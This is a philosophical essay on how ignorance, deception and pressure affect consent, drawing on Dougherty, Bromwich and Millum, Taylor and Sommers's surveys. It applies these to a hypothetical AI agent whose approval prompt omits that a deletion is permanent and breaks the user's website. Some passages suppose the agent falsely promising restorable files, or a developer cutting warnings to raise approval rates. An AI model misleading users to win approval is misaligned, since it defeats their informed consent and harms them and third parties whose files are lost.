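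Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, an article about pressure in contract law, give reasons for thinking that consent needs a moral sense of this kind. They point out that someone with a gun to her head still weighs her options and chooses deliberately, so a threat doesn't work by taking away her ability to choose. They also use a pair of cases from Dougherty in which a customer demands entry to the VIP area of a struggling club. In one, he threatens to stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. The owner feels the same pressure and gives in both times. Kiener and Patterson agree with Dougherty that the owner's consent is valid when the threat is to stay away and invalid when the threat is to lie.

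### What a person must believe to act intentionally

Carbonell Palasí wants to show that some ignorance affects only whether an act is voluntary, not whether it is intentional. He first has to identify the kind of ignorance that does stop an act from being intentional. He argues that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it, as in Maria's case. Maria is an expert skateboarder attempting a 900, a spin of 900 degrees in the air, which she lands between 33 and 40 percent of the time. In mid-air she believes, correctly, that she is doing one. Her belief isn't knowledge, because she could so easily have been wrong, but she has a good plan and excellent control, and she spins intentionally.

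Requiring true belief is also too strict. In a case adapted from the philosopher Donald Davidson, Don is typing on carbon paper to make ten copies at once. He is an expert but pathologically unconfident, and while typing he believes the copies aren't coming out. In fact they are coming out, and he is making them intentionally.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya requires much less, only that the person believe she is doing at least one thing she is intentionally doing. This rules out too little, because if Maria were singing as she spun, her belief that she was singing would meet the requirement, though it has nothing to do with the spin.

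Carbonell Palasí's own condition connects the two descriptions. A person who is doing A intentionally must be doing something, B, and believe it possible that she is doing A by doing B. Maria believes that she may complete a 900 by spinning as she does. Don must at least think it possible that typing this way makes ten copies. The condition holds because acting intentionally means carrying out a plan. To plan to do A by doing B, a person has to think of B as a way of doing A, which requires believing that B could amount to A.

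An outcome can seem possible without seeming likely, so a user who doubts that an agent will manage to delete the right files can still delete them intentionally through it, as long as she thinks that approving the request might do it. This belief is necessary for acting intentionally, but not sufficient. If Dana had suspected that the deletion might leave holes in her website and had gone ahead anyway, she would have had the relevant belief, but she wouldn't necessarily have broken her website intentionally, because breaking it wasn't part of her plan.

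### Defining foreground and background ignorance

Let A be the act in question, B something the person does that may amount to A, and C some further act that she may also be performing by doing B. Foreground ignorance is not realising that by doing B she may be doing A. Background ignorance is not realising that by doing B she may be doing C. (Carbonell Palasí calls them "foreground modal ignorance" and "background modal ignorance", where "modal" refers to the fact that both concern what is possible.)

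His example is a woman named Elizabeth who gives to a charity that secretly spends part of its income on child exploitation. A is donating the money, B is handing over some cash, and C is indirectly financing child exploitation. If Elizabeth didn't realise that she might be donating by handing over the cash, perhaps because she thought she was buying a raffle ticket, she would have foreground ignorance and would not be donating intentionally. If she knows she is donating but doesn't know that she may be financing exploitation, she has background ignorance. She can still carry out her plan to donate by handing over cash, because financing exploitation was not part of the plan.

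Carbonell Palasí holds that every voluntary act is intentional, though some intentional acts are not voluntary. Foreground ignorance prevents an act from being intentional, so it also prevents the act from being voluntary. He claims that background ignorance leaves the act intentional, but can stop it from being voluntary when someone uses that ignorance to manipulate the person.

### Elizabeth's donation: ignorance, a threat and a lie

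In the simplest version, Elizabeth doesn't know where the money goes. She doesn't finance child exploitation intentionally or voluntarily, because she doesn't realise that she may be doing so. She does donate intentionally. Nothing in the thesis implies that her donation isn't voluntary, because the claim about background ignorance applies only to manipulation, and nobody has manipulated her.

In another version, a charity worker asks Elizabeth for a donation and, before she can answer, threatens to kill her master, Ludwig, if she refuses. Elizabeth pays. She donates intentionally, since she means to hand over the money and does. Carbonell Palasí follows Hyman in saying that she doesn't donate voluntarily. She may have had her own reasons for giving, such as wanting to help people in need, but she ultimately gave to keep Ludwig safe, and the worker forced that reason on her.

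The version with a lie takes place later, when Elizabeth has learned to distrust charities. When a different worker approaches her, she says explicitly that she will give nothing unless the worker assures her that the money won't finance child exploitation. The worker gives the assurance, knowing it is false. She believes it and donates.

This donation is still intentional. Elizabeth planned to donate by handing over money, she thought it possible, and she did it under her own control. The lie gave her no false belief about whether she was donating. Carbonell Palasí nonetheless concludes that her consent was invalid and that she therefore didn't donate voluntarily. His first reason is that the lie put a false premise into her deliberation and that premise decided the matter, so her will wasn't properly involved in the decision. His second reason is that the lie got her to do something with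 an effect she had just said she didn't want. Siding with the legal philosopher Victor Tadros against Dougherty, he adds that the lie invalidates her consent as long as it caused that consent, even if she would have agreed on hearing the truth.

In both the lie and the threat, another person gives Elizabeth the reason she acts on, and does so to get her to act. No one does this in the plain-ignorance version, even though she is just as wrong about where her money goes.

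### Objections to the argument from deception

Carbonell Palasí replies to three objections, and his replies show how much he is willing to concede. One objection is that deliberately misinforming someone doesn't always invalidate her consent, since she might have had her own reasons for doing what she unwittingly agreed to. He answers with paternalistic manipulation, in which somebody tricks a person into something she does value. She may be glad of the result and still feel that the trick deprived her of the chance to think about it properly.

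Carbonell Palasí associates a rights-based version of the same objection with Hallie Liberto and Robert Jubb. In this version, a lie may not invalidate consent if the person deceived had no right to the truth, as when someone lies to a sexual partner about his political affiliation. Carbonell Palasí concedes that the partner may have no legitimate complaint, but he maintains that she didn't act voluntarily. He says we should accept that it is sometimes morally legitimate for people not to act voluntarily.

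That concession creates a problem for an early step in his argument, where he moves from the invalidity of Elizabeth's consent to the claim that she didn't donate voluntarily. If people can act non-voluntarily without having any complaint, then showing that an act wasn't voluntary no longer shows that anybody wronged the person who did it. The club cases raise a similar problem. The owner opens the VIP area mainly to avoid the loss, whether the customer threatens a boycott or a slander. A test based only on what caused the consent gives the same result in both cases, so the theory also has to take into account whether the pressure was wrongful. The same presumably goes for lies. He can still argue that Elizabeth had a right to know what she was paying for, and a single case is enough to refute the general claim that all intentional acts are voluntary.

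Another objection starts from the view, held by philosophers such as Anscombe and Davidson, that an action is one event with many descriptions, and that the person acts intentionally under at least one of them. Elizabeth reaches out her arm, hands over money, donates, and finances exploitation, all in a single event. If the lie stops her from donating voluntarily, it seems to stop her from reaching out her arm voluntarily too, and then she does nothing voluntarily. Carbonell Palasí accepts this conclusion. He says that every action must be intentional under some description, and voluntary in the sense of being under the person's control, but that it need not be free from manipulation under any description.

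He may be entitled to say so, but the result is very blunt. Suppose the agent meant to deceive Dana when it told her she could restore the photos, but a bug made it move them to the trash instead of deleting them permanently. The thesis implies that she approved nothing voluntarily, even though she got exactly what she had agreed to. On Tilton and Ichikawa's approach, a person can validly consent to one way of doing a thing and not to another. This gives the more sensible answer that she consented to the recoverable deletion that took place.

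The last and most direct objection draws on what the philosopher Maria Alvarez defends as the Literal Choice View, on which an act is voluntary if it is due to choice in the literal sense. On this view, Elizabeth donated voluntarily because she chose to donate and it was within her control to keep her money instead. Carbonell Palasí replies with Hyman's distinction between a theoretical idea of choice, in which an alternative is anything the person is literally able to choose, and a practical idea, in which an alternative must also meet certain standards of eligibility. Carbonell Palasí thinks that an option fails to meet those standards when somebody has purposely misinformed the person about it.

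He admits that these standards aren't easy to state. Without them, his reply comes close to restating his conclusion, because Alvarez can ask why being misinformed about an option makes it ineligible rather than just badly understood. Her view has a problem too. If literal choice is enough, then handing over a wallet at gunpoint is also voluntary, and that kind of voluntariness can't be what makes consent valid. Defenders of her view need another explanation of why the robber may not keep the wallet, and the wrongfulness of the threat seems a perfectly good one.

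### Fixing the description first

Whether ignorance is foreground or background depends on the act in question. Suppose Elizabeth donates money without realising that she may be financing child exploitation. Her ignorance makes no difference to whether she donated intentionally, so it is background ignorance with respect to that act. But it is foreground ignorance with respect to financing exploitation, because it means she didn't do that intentionally.

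Whether a fact Dana didn't know is foreground or background therefore depends partly on how the act is described. A company can turn almost everything it failed to mention into background by describing the act broadly, as "managing your storage", while a critic can turn the same omission into foreground by describing the act as "wrecking Dana's portfolio". The description must not depend on either side's interests. The natural way to choose it is to ask, as earlier, what Dana agreed to and which of her rights the act would infringe without her permission.

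It can also be unclear whether a person is ignorant at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes two disputes about what people must be aware of to deserve blame, and both also arise for consent. In its example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. Some philosophers think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed such an injury might result. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might be harmed.

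The more lenient standard works badly for approval prompts. A standing notice that "actions may have unintended effects" would give every user a general belief that something might go wrong, so nobody would count as ignorant. That may be fair when deciding whether to blame a user who carries on regardless, but it is no good for consent, because the notice doesn't help her decide about this deletion. The thesis's own standard, which requires only that the person think an effect possible, is open to the same abuse if a prompt lists every conceivable effect. A user can therefore be free of both foreground and background ignorance in Carbonell Palasí's sense and still be very poorly informed.

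The other dispute is whether the belief must be in the person's mind at the time. Dana may have built her website herself two years ago out of pictures in Old Shoots. She would have said so if asked, but she didn't think of it as she read the prompt. On one view, she was ignorant when she clicked. On the other, she had the belief all along, much as a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy can still be to blame for feeding him the wrong thing. For asking permission, the first, stricter view seems better because a person can't weigh what she isn't thinking about, and a prompt could have reminded Dana in half a line.

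### Why the argument does not reach mere silence

No one knows all the further effects of anything they do. The cash Elizabeth hands over may, several transactions later, be used to buy a burglar's crowbar. If background ignorance alone made acts non-voluntary, no act would be voluntary. Carbonell Palasí avoids this conclusion by limiting his claim to deceptive manipulation, but that limit is hard to reconcile with part of his reasoning.

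Suppose the charity worker honestly believes the assurance because head office has lied to him. The same false premise still decides Elizabeth's deliberation. If her donation is spoiled because a false premise decided it, an honest mistake by the worker should be just as damaging as a lie. If it is spoiled because somebody used her ignorance to direct her, the argument works only if someone did so. (Head office might qualify, but it too could have been mistaken.) The comparison with threats supports the second reading, since a threat is something one person does to another. One could instead drop the requirement of deception and say that only ignorance of important facts counts, but that would be a different theory, in which importance takes the place that Carbonell Palasí gives to manipulation.

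Silence is harder to classify. If the worker says nothing about where the money goes and Elizabeth never asks, her case is the same as the one with plain ignorance, and the thesis gives no reason to deny that her donation is voluntary. But suppose she states her condition and the worker silently holds out the collection box. A cooperative person would have spoken up if the condition weren't met, so his silence conveys that it is. If he knows it isn't, he has deceived her. Similarly, if Dana had told the agent in advance not to lose anything she might want back, a prompt that didn't mention that the deletion was permanent would have come close to a false assurance.

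Dana gave no such instruction. As long as nobody omitted the trash from the prompt in order to get her approval, Carbonell Palasí's argument doesn't show that her approval of the deletion was not voluntary.

### Uninformed or not voluntary

The usual five conditions for informed consent suggest another account of what goes wrong, since they separate disclosure and understanding from voluntariness. On this account, withholding information from Dana makes her consent uninformed but still voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar division in moral responsibility, where philosophers usually ask separately whether a person acted freely and whether she was aware of what she was doing. That is a theory about blame, so it is only an analogy.

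Uninformed consent should be kept separate from involuntary consent because missing facts and threats call for different remedies. More information would not help Elizabeth while Ludwig's life is in danger, but the truth about the charity's accounts would have fixed the problem the lie created. Consent can also be uninformed without anyone intending to deceive. A patient whose doctor forgot to mention a serious risk has not given informed consent, but it would be strange to say that she did not go into surgery voluntarily.

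Another worry comes from the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who argues that theories meant to deepen the everyday idea of the voluntary distort psychological ideas to make sure that moral demands can be met. He thinks we should resist the pressure to deepen it. His objection may well apply to a theory on which Elizabeth doesn't voluntarily reach out her arm, even though she is calm and in full control of her body.

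However, the separation makes lies look too much like oversights. Someone who lies to get a signature uses the signer's beliefs to steer her, which gives her a reason for resentment that a clerk's forgetfulness does not. This steering resembles the illegitimate control that Millum and Bromwich object to in doctors, and a definition of voluntariness that mentions only coercion leaves it out. Kiener and Patterson's account of duress also fits, because they judge duress by whether the party applying the pressure broke the rules for obtaining consent.

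The most defensible position combines both views. Missing information makes consent uninformed, whoever is responsible for the gap. If somebody also used the gap to get the approval, that person manipulated the user, and there is good reason to say she didn't approve voluntarily in the moral sense. When somebody lied about something important, the choice of theory hardly affects the verdict, because informed consent requires both information and voluntariness, so the approval fails either way. The choice matters when nobody lied, because only a critic who relies on information can then ask whether the user knew enough.

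The second kind of case is likely to be common with software. To Dana, a wrong answer about getting the photos back would be just like the charity worker's lie to Elizabeth. But if no person meant her to believe it, the purposeful deception that the thesis requires is missing. Dana's consent is uninformed whether or not anyone can prove a purpose. Evidence of purpose might exist elsewhere, for example if a developer dropped a warning after finding that users approve more often without it.

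### Dana's prompt and a vaguer one

Suppose the act is deleting the 1,200 photographs, as Dana's prompt described it. Dana knew she might be doing this by pressing the button, so she had no foreground ignorance, and she deleted them intentionally through the agent. Her ignorance about the website and Omar was background. Her ignorance about the trash was also background if "deleting" covers both moving files to the trash and destroying them.

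The result changes if we describe the action differently. If the question is whether Dana agreed to change her public website, her ignorance was foreground, because she had no idea that pressing the button could do that. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that her approval did not cover the 90 files. If the question is whether she agreed to destroy the photos permanently, whether her ignorance was foreground depends on how she understood "delete". It was foreground if she pictured the trash and never considered that the files might disappear at once. If she thought they might and hoped it wouldn't happen, her ignorance was not foreground, though she was still badly informed.

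Dana's ignorance may excuse her for the loss of Omar's files, even though it can't substitute for his consent. If she didn't realise he would lose anything, she didn't destroy his work intentionally. Aristotle would ask whether she was ignorant through carelessness, since he thinks people can be responsible for not knowing. Many philosophers agree that ignorance is no excuse if the person is to blame for it, as John may be if he threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread. Some add that the person must have committed the earlier lapse knowingly. On that view, Dana would be to blame only if it had occurred to her that the shared folder might be affected and she had decided not to check.

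Now suppose the agent had asked only "Tidy up Old Shoots?" and deleted the same 1,200 photos. Dana might have imagined it sorting the pictures into subfolders by date. In that case she didn't realise that pressing the button might delete anything, so her ignorance of the deletion was foreground ignorance. She tidied the folder intentionally, or tried to, but she didn't delete the photos intentionally, and on Carbonell Palasí's view she didn't delete them voluntarily either. Even if the developer chose the word "tidy" without meaning to deceive her, Dana did not approve a deletion.

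The company needed Dana's permission to remove her photographs, not to tidy as such, so the question is whether she consented to the removal. The developer might reply that she approved the tidying and that the deletion was merely one of its background effects, but that reply uses the wrong description of the act.

The vaguer prompt is less clear-cut if Dana remembers that she asked for a smaller storage bill, because sorting files into subfolders doesn't save any space. Tidying also often involves throwing things away. She may well have thought it possible that some files would be deleted, and on the thesis's definition she then had no foreground ignorance of deletion. But suspecting that "tidy up" might involve deleting a few blurred shots is very different from agreeing to lose 1,200 photographs. Believing that something is possible is only the minimum an intentional act requires, and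 a user can believe it without agreeing to the act.

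## Judge whether the missing fact mattered to the decision

Dana also didn't know which city the storage company kept her files in. Nobody would say this spoiled her consent, because she wouldn't have cared. But the gaps on her website may have spoiled it if she would have refused had she known about them. Philosophers disagree about how much a fact must bear on a decision before ignorance of it defeats consent, and about whether it matters that somebody hid the fact. Most of their examples concern sex, but they argue largely from people's rights over their bodies and property, so much of the argument also applies to a folder of photographs.

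### Deal-breakers

Under the strictest test, from *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty, 2013), deception about a deal-breaker always invalidates consent, however trivial the deal-breaker seems to other people. A deal-breaker is a feature of an act that makes the person unwilling, all things considered, to go along with it. If Dana would have disliked the permanence of the deletion but still approved it, the permanence was not a deal-breaker. Harm to someone else can be a deal-breaker, so Omar's loss may be one for Dana even though she has no power to waive his rights.

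Dougherty is arguing against the common view that lying about one's job, hair colour or romantic intentions to get someone into bed is only a minor wrong. In his example, Victoria will sleep only with someone who shares her love of nature and peace. Chloe, a soldier, claims to have been in a war zone as a humanitarian and pretends to love animals, and the two spend the night together. Anyone who says that Victoria validly consented has to treat Chloe's career as a peripheral feature of the encounter. Dougherty objects that ranking features this way means judging which reasons for refusing sex are good ones, and that this is for Victoria to decide. If each person decides for herself which features are central, the obvious way to identify them is to ask which ones made the difference to her.

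Dougherty also has a case about property, which is closer to Dana's. Aisha wants to bring her Chihuahua into a man's apartment. She knows that he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him the dog is a Great Dane, and he hands over his key. She can't defend herself by saying that he agreed to let her dog in. This is clearest if he told her, "as long as it isn't a Chihuahua", but Dougherty thinks he didn't need to say so if Aisha knew how he felt. The same is true if she didn't know and lied just in case he objected, because the lie was meant to get around an objection that he turned out to have. A developer who removes a warning just in case it puts users off is in much the same position.

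Dougherty's most ambitious argument also covers honest mistakes. He claims that we waive the rights we intend to waive, and that our intentions have unstated limits. Someone who means to buy a puppy doesn't intend to buy a rabid one, even if rabies never crosses her mind. So a person consents to an event only if she would still go along with it if she knew its features. She doesn't have to know them all, which would be impossible. On this account, nobody has to list everything a deletion will do, but if one omitted feature would have stopped Dana, she did not consent, even if nobody knew about it.

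### Stalin's skis and other objections

Dougherty discusses a case that he finds troubling for his own view. Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that her consent is invalid. He says Candace seems innocent because her ignorance fully excuses her. He then changes the story so that Candace knows both the history of the skis and Courtney's scruples. In this version, Courtney clearly hasn't consented. But her consent depends on her own attitudes or words, which are the same in both versions, so she didn't consent in the first one either.

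If that is right, and Dana's state of mind is the same in both cases, her consent can't be valid when nobody knew about a side effect but invalid when somebody left it out, though the blame would differ.

In *Lies, Control, and Consent* (2018), Bromwich and Millum, who also hold that consent covers only what both parties understood, agree with Dougherty about lies but reject that explanation. They point out that anyone with reason to think consent may well be invalid has a duty to check. If a patient seems confused after a head injury, the doctor must assess his capacity, even if that takes hours and requires a psychiatrist. Suppose Owen and Riya, who barely know each other, are about to sleep together after a good first date. Very probably some fact about one of them would put the other off, such as a vote in the last election or unwashed hands. If any such fact invalidated consent, they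 would have a duty to spend at least an hour going through the possibilities first, which is absurd.

The objection is weaker against an agent. Software can quickly compare 1,200 files with a website, and a photographer's objections to losing photographs are fairly predictable. But no one can search for every fact that might deter some user, and asking Dana about each one would overwhelm her.

Bromwich and Millum also think that Dougherty's test doesn't distinguish invalid consent from regret. Suppose Owen admits that he is married, and Riya, who disapproves of adultery, sleeps with him anyway and feels terrible. She would have refused if she had known how bad she would feel. If that feeling is a feature of the act, her consent was invalid under the test, even though she seems to have just made a bad decision. Similarly, a user might approve a deletion knowing every fact about it and miss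 the photographs months later. Dougherty could exclude later feelings, but he would need a principled way to do so, since the pain of an operation is surely one of its features.

Their remaining objection is that the test lets later approval make bad consent valid. If Riya learned that Owen had lied about being single and found she didn't mind, her earlier consent would become valid. This objection seems less damaging, because Dougherty can reply that the test concerns what she would have decided at the time, which a change of heart the next morning doesn't alter.

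A referee raised a further objection with Bromwich and Millum, that the test's result can depend on which other facts the person learns. Riya might refuse Owen if she learned about his taste in television, but agree again if she also learned that he always stands up to bullies. Dana might refuse on hearing that her website used 90 of the files, then approve on hearing that the company hosting the site kept its own copies. The question of what she would have done "had she known" has no definite answer until someone specifies what else she would have known. The fairest way to ask it is to suppose she knew all the important facts about the loss, including the reassuring ones.

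### Control over the decision

Bromwich and Millum think Dougherty has confused what a person must understand with what the other party must disclose. In their view, a hidden deal-breaker invalidates consent because someone used it to control the decision. The person asking for consent must know a fact that would settle the matter, have reason to think it would, and deceive the other person about it.

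In their example, Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him, or, knowing that he worries about refugees, she could pretend to be collecting for refugee children and keep the money. They argue that the lie controls him just as surely as the threat would. Leaving something out can also be deceptive, as when a doctor lists a drug's side effects but omits a serious one.

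This explanation avoids the trouble with regret, because nobody controlled Riya when Owen told her the truth. It also implies that Courtney's consent was valid in the original story, because Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did and so couldn't steer her.

This reasoning is less appealing in Dana's case. If nobody checked whether the website used the files, nobody had a fact to hide, so her consent passes this test. A company could then protect itself by making sure its agent never checked. Bromwich and Millum address this worry about wilful ignorance in earlier work on medical research. Another difficulty is that the people in their examples know what they are hiding and why. A language model may leave a fact out of a prompt without anyone having decided that it should, and it is unclear who would then be controlling Dana.

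### Strong and weak deal-breakers

The philosopher Neil Manson defends a more lenient position, which Bromwich and Millum describe in order to criticise. He compares lies with threats. A feeble threat may get someone to comply without making her compliance involuntary, but a threat to her life makes it involuntary. Manson thinks deception also undermines voluntariness by degrees, and invalidates consent only when it hides a strong deal-breaker.

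He measures a deal-breaker's strength by how different things would have to be for the person not to mind. If the fact was barely enough to change her decision, she would have agreed in many situations very like her own, and the deal-breaker is weak. It is strong if she would have agreed only in circumstances quite unlike her own. A lover's income, age or taste in music will usually be a weak deal-breaker.

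This has some appeal for everyday software. Suppose Dana would have refused a permanent deletion only because she was in a cautious mood that morning. It seems heavy-handed to say the company therefore had no permission to touch her files.

Bromwich and Millum reply with the example of a woman who cares just enough about fidelity to refuse a married man. He lies to her about being married, and the next morning he points out that she wouldn't have minded if her life had gone slightly differently. She can answer that he deceived her in the life she has. His lie controlled her decision completely, however close she was to deciding otherwise. They accept that threats come in degrees, but say this is because we ask what it would be reasonable for the actual person to resist.

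The reply works well when someone has lied. Manson's idea may be more useful for judging what a developer should have foreseen, since almost any photographer would object to losing her portfolio, but few developers could predict an objection that came from a passing mood.

### A lie that did not change the outcome

Victor Tadros holds that a lie that causes someone to consent invalidates the consent, even if they would have consented knowing the truth. In this respect his view goes further than Dougherty's. Carbonell Palasí applied Tadros's view to Elizabeth's donation.

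A lie can be the reason for a decision that the person would have made anyway. Suppose the agent falsely tells Dana that she can restore the photos, and she approves for that reason. If it had told her the truth, she would have hesitated, remembered the backup drive in her studio and approved anyway. The truth would not have been a deal-breaker for her. For Dougherty, a lie doesn't affect consent if the person would have made the same choice knowing the truth.

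A good argument on the other side is that the only decision Dana made depended on the lie. A company can't act on an approval it has merely predicted, so it would be odd if it could excuse a lie by saying that Dana would have approved the action had she known the truth.

However, even a very small lie can be a cause of someone's consent. Dougherty mentions someone who pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation, which eventually leads to sex. Without the lie they might never have spoken, but nobody would conclude that the sex was non-consensual. A defender of the causal test would have to limit it to lies that supplied one of the person's reasons for agreeing. Even then, the test concerns deception, so it does not by itself invalidate an approval that rested on an honest mistake.

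### Taylor on autonomy and consent

Most writers say missing facts matter because someone who acts on a false belief isn't fully autonomous, or self-directing. But Taylor (2024) argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither false beliefs nor ignorance compromises autonomy.

Taylor's main example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland and knows raccoons only from cartoons, so he believes they are a few inches long. When he meets ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. He would not have called if he had known their normal size, but he still made up his own mind to call. Taylor argues that whether Seamus directed himself must depend on facts about Seamus, not on the size of raccoons. He also notes that Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, while Catholics accept them. At least one group is almost certainly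 mistaken about what God wants, but members of both seem to make their own decisions.

In Taylor's view, another person compromises a patient's autonomy by taking over the decision. He imagines a patient who will not take any drug with sexual side effects, and three doctors. The first wants him to take a drug that has them and tells him that it doesn't. The second honestly believes that the drug has none. The third gives him a list of side effects that someone else wrote, knows that it omits the sexual ones, and is too lazy to mention them, but would tell the truth if he asked. Only the first doctor usurps the patient's autonomy, because only she intends to decide for him. An agent that passes on a tool's incomplete description, without aiming to get approval, is most like the third doctor.

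Taylor thinks consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. Suppose a woman believes that no one should intentionally break human skin, and thinks that a lung biopsy involves only a tube down the throat. Her doctor doesn't know about the misunderstanding. She agrees to the biopsy and wakes to find that someone has cut her open. Taylor says that she acted autonomously throughout but did not consent to the procedure. He compares her to someone who autonomously tries to marry but fails because they use the wrong words at the wedding.

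Taylor therefore agrees with Dougherty's 2013 view that a deal-breaker can defeat consent even when nobody is at fault, and that Courtney did not consent to storing the skis. Dougherty has since moved away from this position. Taylor reports that by 2021 Dougherty held that consent requires outward behaviour, so intentions alone don't determine what it covers. According to Taylor, Dougherty would now say that the woman did consent to the biopsy.

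Taylor also makes an exception for better alternatives. Someone who agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom he prefers, is available has still consented to date Jill. Similarly, if Dana's storage company was offering a free upgrade that she would have chosen over deleting anything, her ignorance of the offer doesn't show that she never agreed to the deletion. Her consent might still be less than fully informed, since doctors are supposed to tell patients about alternatives. Taylor's exception is sensible because without it, almost nobody who missed a bargain would have consented to their purchase.

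The raccoon argument is open to doubt. Taylor allows that a doctor's intentions can affect a patient's autonomy because those intentions are about the patient's mental states. But a mismatch between the patient's belief and the drug is also partly a fact about the patient's mental states, and it isn't obvious why only the doctor's intentions should count. Even so, it helps to ask separately whether Dana consented and whether anyone steered her. Taylor thinks a patient's consent should pass both tests.

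### Error, suspended judgment and general warnings

In *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance*, Keren and Lev (2022) keep the usual connection between consent and autonomy but argue that valid consent requires far less knowledge than the standard account suggests. They distinguish error, in which a person believes something false, from "suspending ignorance", in which she knows that she doesn't know and holds no belief either way. They argue that error often undermines valid consent but suspending ignorance does not. This would explain why people can volunteer for research or accept treatment when nobody fully knows the effects.

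Suppose Dana's prompt had ended with "This may have unintended effects", and she approved. Under Keren and Lev's distinction, the warning's value depends on how it affected her beliefs. One user might read it, realise that she has no idea what else uses these files, and decide that $8 a month is worth the risk. She has suspended judgment, and her ignorance doesn't prevent valid consent. Another might go on believing that deleted files go to the trash. The warning gave her no reason to question that belief, so she is still mistaken.

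A user may also have no belief about a side effect because it never occurred to her. Dana may not have thought about Omar when she read the prompt. If so, she neither suspended judgment about his files, which requires having the question in mind, nor consciously believed they were safe. Her case seems closer to error, because she acted as though nobody else would lose anything, but the distinction between error and suspended judgment doesn't settle it.

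A general warning will probably leave most users mistaken or unaware, because an agent could attach the same sentence to every action it takes. A specific admission, such as "I have not checked whether your website uses these files," would work much better because Dana would know what to suspend judgment about. An agent can include it even when no one knows the answer.

Suspended judgment is also a poor basis for consent if the other party has the missing information. Suppose the company knows that its tool deletes files permanently, but its prompt warns only that there "may" be unintended effects, which suggests that nobody knows. Bromwich and Millum could treat this as deceptive, as they do the doctor's incomplete list of side effects. It would be different if Dana had said that she didn't want the details, because she would then have chosen not to learn them.

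### What ordinary people count as consent

In *Commonsense Consent* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2020), Sommers studied whether people outside philosophy think deception invalidates consent. She wrote short stories in which one person agrees to something after the other lies about what they know is a deal-breaker. In one, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank falsely tells her that he is single. Participants rated whether Ellen gave consent on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and only 12 percent chose a number below 50. They still rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness.

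The pattern held when the lie was about insurance cover for surgery, the purpose of a police search, the aim of a research study, or termites in a house. Sommers then gave five of the stories to a nationally representative sample of 252 people, of whom 231 passed an attention check. Most again saw consent in each story. Her later studies compared lies with other ways of overcoming someone's objection.

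| Study | Participants | Comparison | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 97, 58, 51 and 48 in separate groups | Lies about sex, surgery, a search, research and a house sale | 77, 67, 82, 73 and 73 out of 100 |
| 2a | 101 | Sex after a lie about a Zika test, or after a refusal | 4.80 or 2.63 out of 7 |
| 2b | 101 | Bunion surgery after a lie about insurance, or after a refusal | 42 or 8 out of 100 |
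| 3a | 111 | Sex after a lie about marriage, or after a threat to reveal a secret | 76 or 31 out of 100 |
| 3b | 151 | Sex after a lie, a threat or heavy drinking | 5.46, 3.15 or 3.92 out of 7 |
| 4 | 152 | Lies about being married, having HIV or being the woman's boyfriend | 79, 46 or 26 out of 100 |

In Studies 3a and 3b, participants rated the woman's consent much lower when a man threatened her or got her drunk, even though she still agreed. This suggests they did not take "consent" to mean only that the person said yes. In the surgery study, participants also thought the doctor deserved less punishment for operating if he had first obtained a yes by lying, which suggests they thought the yes changed what he was entitled to do.

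The fifth study, with 604 participants, examined which lies people think defeat consent. In one story, Brett volunteers as a model patient for medical students to do something useful. Some participants read that the professor lied about whether the students would learn anything new. Others read that the professor promised to examine Brett's abdomen but examined his ears instead. Participants recognised that the usefulness of the exam mattered more to Brett, yet they saw less consent when the professor lied about the body part. Stories about a tattoo and a purchase gave the same result. Sommers concludes that ordinary judgments of consent depend on whether the lie changes what the act is, not on how much the lie matters to the person, which resembles the legal distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement.

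If Sommers is right, most people would probably say that Dana consented to deleting her photos, since the prompt correctly named the act. They might not say so if the prompt had asked only to "tidy up" the folder. These are guesses, because all the deception in Sommers's stories is deliberate. She excluded omissions and mistakes, so her studies don't cover a prompt that simply leaves something out.

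The majority view is also weaker in some studies than the headline result suggests. In the bunion study, the average rating after a lie was 42, below the middle of the scale, and 60 percent of those participants said they would find the doctor liable for battery. Sommers estimates that between an eighth and a half of participants across the studies disagreed with the majority.

Sommers notes that a survey shows what people think and doesn't establish what is right. A company doesn't have Dana's permission just because strangers believe she gave it. Popular opinion may still affect the conventions that help determine what an approval covers. Sommers also warns that victims of deception may not complain because they mistakenly believe they waived their rights. So a company shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its users' consent was valid.

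### Dana's case in two versions

In the first version, Dana tells the agent, "Touch nothing the website uses." It then shows her the same prompt as before, she approves, and 90 pictures disappear from her website. In the second, she doesn't give that instruction, and she would have approved even if the prompt had mentioned the website, because she was about to replace every picture on it. The table covers only the missing fact about the website.

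| Test | She said "touch nothing the website uses" | She would have approved anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Any deal-breaker (Dougherty in 2013) | Invalid, whether or not anyone knew | Valid, even if someone lied |
| Deception that caused the consent (Tadros) | Invalid if a deception led her to approve; otherwise no verdict | Invalid if a deception led her to approve; otherwise no verdict |
| Strong deal-breakers only (Manson) | Invalid if someone deceived her, since an explicit ban suggests a strong deal-breaker | Valid |
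| Control (Bromwich and Millum) | Invalid if someone knew and hid it; less clear if nobody checked | Valid, though a lie would still wrong her |
| Consent and autonomy (Taylor) | No consent, whether or not anyone knew | She consented, but not autonomously if someone deceived her into it |
| Error or suspended judgment (Keren and Lev) | Probably invalid, since she wrongly believed the website was safe | Unclear, since error only "often" undermines consent |

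The instruction makes the first version fairly easy to judge. If someone knew about the 90 files and hid them from Dana, the company fails every test. If nobody checked, the control test is somewhat open to argument. But the instruction had already limited what Dana's click could cover, so the company can't claim permission to delete those files, whatever it knew.

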